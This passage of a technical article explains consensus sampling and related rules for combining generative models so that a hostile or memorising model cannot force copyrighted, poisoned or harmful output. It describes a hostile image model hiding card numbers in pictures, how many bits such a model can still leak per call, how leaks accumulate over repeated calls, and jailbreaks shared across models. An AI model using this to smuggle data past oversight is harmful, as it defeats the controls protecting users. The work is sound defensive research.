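In an image experiment, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two pictures to a standard set of 50,000 small images, until the copies made up about 2% of the data. They used a variant that draws from a model trained on all the data and redraws if that model gives the picture more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times the probability that either model trained on half the data gives it. The test rejected only 3.5% of draws, and none of 2,000 outputs was a copy. A threshold as high as 2⁵⁰⁰ can still catch copies because, Vyas and colleagues estimate, a model would produce a particular image by chance with a probability of roughly 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰.

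They also combined two 350-million-parameter language models token by token. Prediction improved slightly under both rules. Under the minimum rule, the average k per token was about 7% of the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the tokens are. If these averages hold for a memorised text, its probability under the safe model therefore falls with length much faster than the limit loosens.

### Copying despite the guarantee

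In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2026) proves that a model can satisfy the guarantee and still copy. One of his proofs uses an artificial training method that indexes every work by its ideas, which are not copyrightable. When a prompt describes those ideas, the model reproduces the work.

Suppose only one of the two models has memorised the work. Given the prompt, it assigns the work a probability of 1 and every other text 0. The other model assigns the work a tiny probability, say 10⁻⁵⁰. The minimum of the two probabilities is then 10⁻⁵⁰ for the work and 0 for every other text, so rescaling gives the work a probability of 1. The memorising model has vetoed every alternative, just as a hostile expert would.

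This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's k depends on the prompt. The overlap here is also 10⁻⁵⁰, so the limit on the risk is 10⁻⁵⁰ / 10⁻⁵⁰, or 100%, which rules nothing out.

Fixing k for all prompts solves this problem but leaves another. Cohen shows that a user who may ask enough questions can sometimes recover the entire training set, however small k is. Suppose the safe model answers every question with a fair coin flip, while the trained model answers questions about individual bits of its data correctly 51% of the time. Then k is only 0.03 bits, but if a user asks about the same bit 24,000 times, the majority answer is right 99.9% of the time.

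Cohen grants that near access-freeness may still offer useful protection in many natural settings. His proofs show what the definition permits, and no ordinary training method works like his filing system. But a definition meant to cover hostile experts also has to cover unusual methods like that one.

### Budgets that grow with the text

Long texts cause a more practical problem. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (Chen, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) estimated the divergence for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on medical abstracts and found that it grew roughly in proportion to text length. In a separate test with a small word-prediction model, a stricter rejection threshold lowered the limit only up to a point, because the limit also depends on how much the two safe models differ.

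He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, give the designer direct control over the divergence. They combine a safe model, trained only on openly licensed text, with a stronger model that may have memorised protected works. At each token they look for the distribution closest to the stronger model whose KL divergence from the safe model stays within a budget. The solution is a weighted geometric mean:

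p(x) = p_safe(x)^(λ/(1 + λ)) × p_strong(x)^(1/(1 + λ)) / Z

λ can be zero when the models agree, leaving the strong model unconstrained. It rises when they disagree sharply, as happens when the strong model starts to recite memorized text, so that the safe model dominates. Unused budget carries over to later tokens. Across six pairs of models, the method removed up to 75% of the measured difference in copying between the strong and the safe model. With a small safe model next to Llama 3.1 70B, generation took 1.1 times as long as with the large model alone.

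The formal guarantee provides much less protection than these measurements suggest. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, compares the budget with a passage's surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of its probability under the safe model. A model that always recites the passage has a KL divergence from the safe model equal to that surprisal, so any budget at least that large permits constant recitation. At the setting He and colleagues chose, 3 units per token, a 200-token reply has a budget of 600. The median surprisal of a protected 50-token stretch was about 160. The budget exceeded the surprisal of all 758 protected passages that Vijayavallabh tested, so the guarantee did not rule out constant recitation of any of them. Even at 0.5 units per token, the guarantee only limits the chance of reciting a 50-token stretch with the median surprisal to 63%.

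Copying doesn't necessarily occur when a guarantee fails to rule it out. In Vijayavallabh's tests, near-verbatim copying appeared only when the budget per token approached or exceeded the passage's surprisal per token. The reduction that He and colleagues measured therefore still holds as an experimental result, though no proof supports it.

Vijayavallabh also describes a rule whose guarantee doesn't weaken as the text gets longer. The safe model writes n complete drafts, and any scoring method can be used to pick one. A text can appear only if it is among the drafts, so its probability is at most n times what the safe model gives it. With 64 drafts, the limit for the same 50-token stretch is below 1 in 10⁶⁷. But the rule never uses the stronger model to write, so it can't produce anything the safe model couldn't have written.

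### Letting a majority decide

All these methods assume that someone knows which model is safe, or that each danger is confined to one model. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume only that some number of the experts are safe, without knowing which, and allow the rest to be faulty or hostile.

One candidate rule takes the median of the experts' probabilities for each output, then rescales. If a majority of the experts are safe, the median lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe experts assign to that output. For it to fall outside that range, the other experts would have to hold the middle position and every position on one side of it, and they are too few to do so.

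The upper limit means that, before rescaling, the median's total for unsafe outputs is at most the sum of the safe experts' risks. The lower limit means that the normaliser is at least the safe experts' overlap. Together they give

risk ≤ (sum of the safe experts' risks) / (overlap of the safe experts)

Under the rescaled median, a hostile minority can neither push an output through nor block one on which the majority agrees. But a lone expert also loses its veto, even when it is right. If only one expert in five recognises a danger, the median won't reflect it. No one knows how to sample efficiently from the rescaled median when the outputs are long texts.

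### Consensus sampling, line by line

Consensus sampling solves the problem of drawing outputs and drops the unlimited rescaling. It needs n experts that can each generate outputs and calculate the probability of any output. The designer chooses s, the number of experts assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts.

1. Pick one of the n experts at random and let it generate an output y. This is the same as drawing y from the equal-weight mixture.
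2. Ask every expert for its probability of y, and sort the n values.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest values by the average of all n values. The ratio is never above one.
4. Return y with a probability equal to that ratio.
5. Otherwise discard y and start again. After R failed attempts, return nothing.

If all the experts give y similar probabilities, the ratio is close to one and the algorithm usually accepts y. If one expert gives y a far higher probability than the rest, the ratio is close to zero. The algorithm therefore rarely accepts an output that only one expert would have produced, even if it looks harmless.

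The limit on the risk takes a few lines to prove. Let m(y) be the mixture's probability of y, and let a(y) be the average of the s smallest values.

1. One attempt returns y with probability m(y) × a(y) / m(y) = a(y).
2. Choose any fixed group of s experts. At every y, the s smallest values have an average no higher than the group's average, so a(y) is at most the group's average probability of y.
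3. Adding up over all unsafe outputs, one attempt returns something unsafe with a probability no higher than the group's average risk.
4. There are at most R attempts, so the overall risk is at most R times the group's average risk.

Because the group can be any s experts, the limit holds for the safest s:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safest s experts)

This formula doesn't depend on the other experts' risks or on the overlap. The overlap affects only how often the algorithm abstains. If Z is the sum of a(y) over all outputs, each attempt succeeds with probability Z, and the algorithm returns nothing after R attempts with probability (1 − Z)^R.

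### What abstaining changes

With unlimited attempts, the algorithm would keep drawing until something passed, however small Z was, and its output would follow the rescaled distribution a(y) / Z. When s = 1, this is the rescaled minimum. Stopping after R attempts prevents a tiny Z from inflating whatever probability remains.

The rescaled minimum had a risk of 98% in the example where the experts disagreed about the safe replies. With s at 1 and R at 5, consensus sampling returns the unsafe reply in that example 0.05% of the time and otherwise abstains. Abstention also lowers the risk in Cohen's example, where the algorithm would return the memorised work with a probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁵⁰ and otherwise return nothing.

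Such silence is safe but useless, and a larger s makes the algorithm useful again when one expert is hostile. The next table uses the ten experts from an earlier example. Nine are honest and assign a probability of one in a million to a harmful reply and the rest to a safe reply. The hostile expert assigns probability 1 to the harmful reply and 0 to the safe one.

| Rule | Harmful reply | Safe reply | No output |
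|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum, rescaled | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixture | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Median, rescaled | 0.0001% | 99.9999% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, s = 1, R = 5 | 0.0005% | 0% | 99.9995% |
| Consensus sampling, s = 9, R = 5 | 0.0001% | 99.998% | 0.002% |

With s at 1, every expert keeps a full veto and no expert can force an output, but a hostile expert can block all output. With s at 9, a hostile expert can neither force an output nor block all output, but the system relies on nine experts being safe. If only one of ten experts recognised a danger and the other nine gave the harmful reply a high probability, an s of 9 would let the reply through. An s of 10 accepts every draw and returns the plain mixture. The designer has to choose between letting a single expert block a harmful reply and keeping the system working when a single expert is faulty.

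Kalai and colleagues prove that, for given experts and a given s, any rule that abstains less often than consensus sampling has a worst-case risk that is a larger multiple of the safe experts' average risk.

They also describe the power a hostile expert still has. The algorithm behaves exactly as if the s safe experts had written R drafts and the other experts could influence only which draft is returned, if any. This choice has R + 1 possible outcomes, so it can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits.

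### The hidden card numbers

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on steganography, the hiding of secret messages in ordinary-looking content. A hostile model could use steganography to smuggle data out in a picture, and if the scheme is good, nobody can detect the message by inspecting the picture. Comparing the experts' probabilities reveals it, because the model that hid the message gives that exact picture a much higher probability than an ordinary model would.

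The test used the image generator Janus-Pro-7B with 30 short prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the generator. The third encoded a fictitious 20-digit card number in each picture. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of its pictures. Kalai and colleagues set s to 2 and report these rates, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Pictures with a hidden number | No output |
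|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.53) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.12) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.12) | 0.37 (0.20 to 0.56) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.12) | 0.23 (0.10 to 0.42) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.12) | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.27) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.12) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.12) |

The mixture's rate is one third because, by design, one source in three hides a number. With 30 prompts, the results for consensus sampling are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 12%. The proof is much stronger evidence. An ordinary source would encode a particular 67-bit number by accident with probability about 1 in 2⁶⁷ per picture, and four attempts can raise that probability at most fourfold.

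The abstention rates are better than the method would generally achieve, because both ordinary sources are the same model and so overlap completely. The hostile source gives their pictures a probability of zero, so each attempt should succeed half the time. The expected abstention rates are therefore 50%, 25%, 12.5% and about 6%, all within the measured intervals. The measured rate of zero at R = 4 was partly luck. Kalai and colleagues present the test as a check that the mechanism works on real image models, and it doesn't show how often independently developed models would agree.

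### When safe experts rarely agree

Low overlap is the main obstacle to using consensus sampling on language models. Two good writers may agree on everything that matters and still choose different words, and these differences multiply over a long text.

If a majority of the experts are safe, the chance of abstaining is at most (1 − overlap/s)^R, where overlap is measured among the safe experts. With three experts, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, this is 0.9^R, so 22 attempts bring it below 10%. If the two safe experts instead differ as much as in the earlier example, where the normaliser of the geometric mean was 0.95 at each of 100 tokens, their overlap on the whole text is at most 0.6%. If the third expert also vetoes every text, the algorithm needs about 230 attempts for an even chance of returning anything, and the upper limit on the risk rises to about 230 times the safe experts'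 average risk.

Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the experts towards one standard way of answering. Large models could pass short hints to a small, trusted model that writes the final text. Short answers also overlap more. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that a panel of four models from different developers agreed unanimously on 85% of the problems in a mathematics test, and 99.5% of those answers were correct. On a harder science test, only 77% of the unanimous answers were correct because the models shared errors, which the paper calls a floor that agreement can't get below. Abstaining when the experts disagree therefore doesn't catch the mistakes they all make.

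Another approach is to take the minimum of the experts' probabilities for each token. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a separate copy of one base model on each supplier's data, uses this rule to generate new training texts from the copies together, and trains a fresh model on those texts. Suppose one supplier's data makes a token 100 times as likely as under the base model, and another's leaves its probability unchanged. Before rescaling, the average of the two copies' probabilities is about 50 times the base model's, the geometric mean is 10 times, and the minimum is the same as the base model's. In one experiment, the resulting model kept its skill at classifying users' requests and gave less of the unsafe medical advice that fine-tuning had introduced.

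Narang and colleagues also propose a rule that changes the base model's probability for a token only if every copy moved it in the same direction, and then only by the smallest of the changes. One poisoned copy can then block an improvement but can't greatly lower a token's probability to favour the alternatives. These methods never abstain, and they rescale at each token, so they don't limit the risk of a whole text as consensus sampling does.

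Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, object that consensus sampling abstains too often, and that hostile experts can make this worse by giving safe replies low probabilities. Their version always answers. After R failures it picks one of the rejected outputs, and in their experiments it was both more useful and more robust than the original. But their bound on the risk has an extra term, (1 − Z)^R times the chance that the fallback output is unsafe. They treat this term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows, but it shrinks slowly when the experts disagree, because Z is then small. If Z is 0.3%, as in the 100-token example, all ten attempts fail 97% of the time, so nearly every answer comes from the fallback and removing abstention has removed most of the guarantee.

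The guarantee covers each call separately, so leaks can add up over repeated use. With R at 4, a hostile expert can leak at most 2.3 bits per call, so leaking a 67-bit card number takes at least 29 calls, which a busy service answers in moments. Unsafe outputs that get through by chance also accumulate over calls.

### Compared with a filter outside the product

A simpler design keeps the safety judgement out of the product. The base model writes a complete text, and a separate filter passes or blocks it. The filter has a hard veto on a yes-or-no question, so differences in wording between it and the base model don't matter.

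Suppose 10% of the base model's texts are unsafe, and the filter blocks 99% of those but also 5% of safe texts. If a blocked text means no output, 0.1% of requests produce something unsafe and 14.4% produce nothing. If the system redraws until a text passes, the risk of unsafe output rises only to about 0.12%, because most texts pass and so rescaling changes the probabilities little. No product of detailed distributions does as well when its experts give higher probability to different wordings.

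A filter can only block harm it can detect. Hidden messages and some security flaws planted in code can be impossible to detect in the finished output. Consensus sampling can suppress them without a definition of what is unsafe, but it fails where the experts share a fault. Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safety training, work on many models at once. In those cases, a filter may still catch the harmful output.

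A filter can be placed after consensus sampling without weakening the limit on the risk, because it only turns some outputs into abstentions. But if the system tries again after the filter blocks a text, each new run of up to R attempts adds to that limit.
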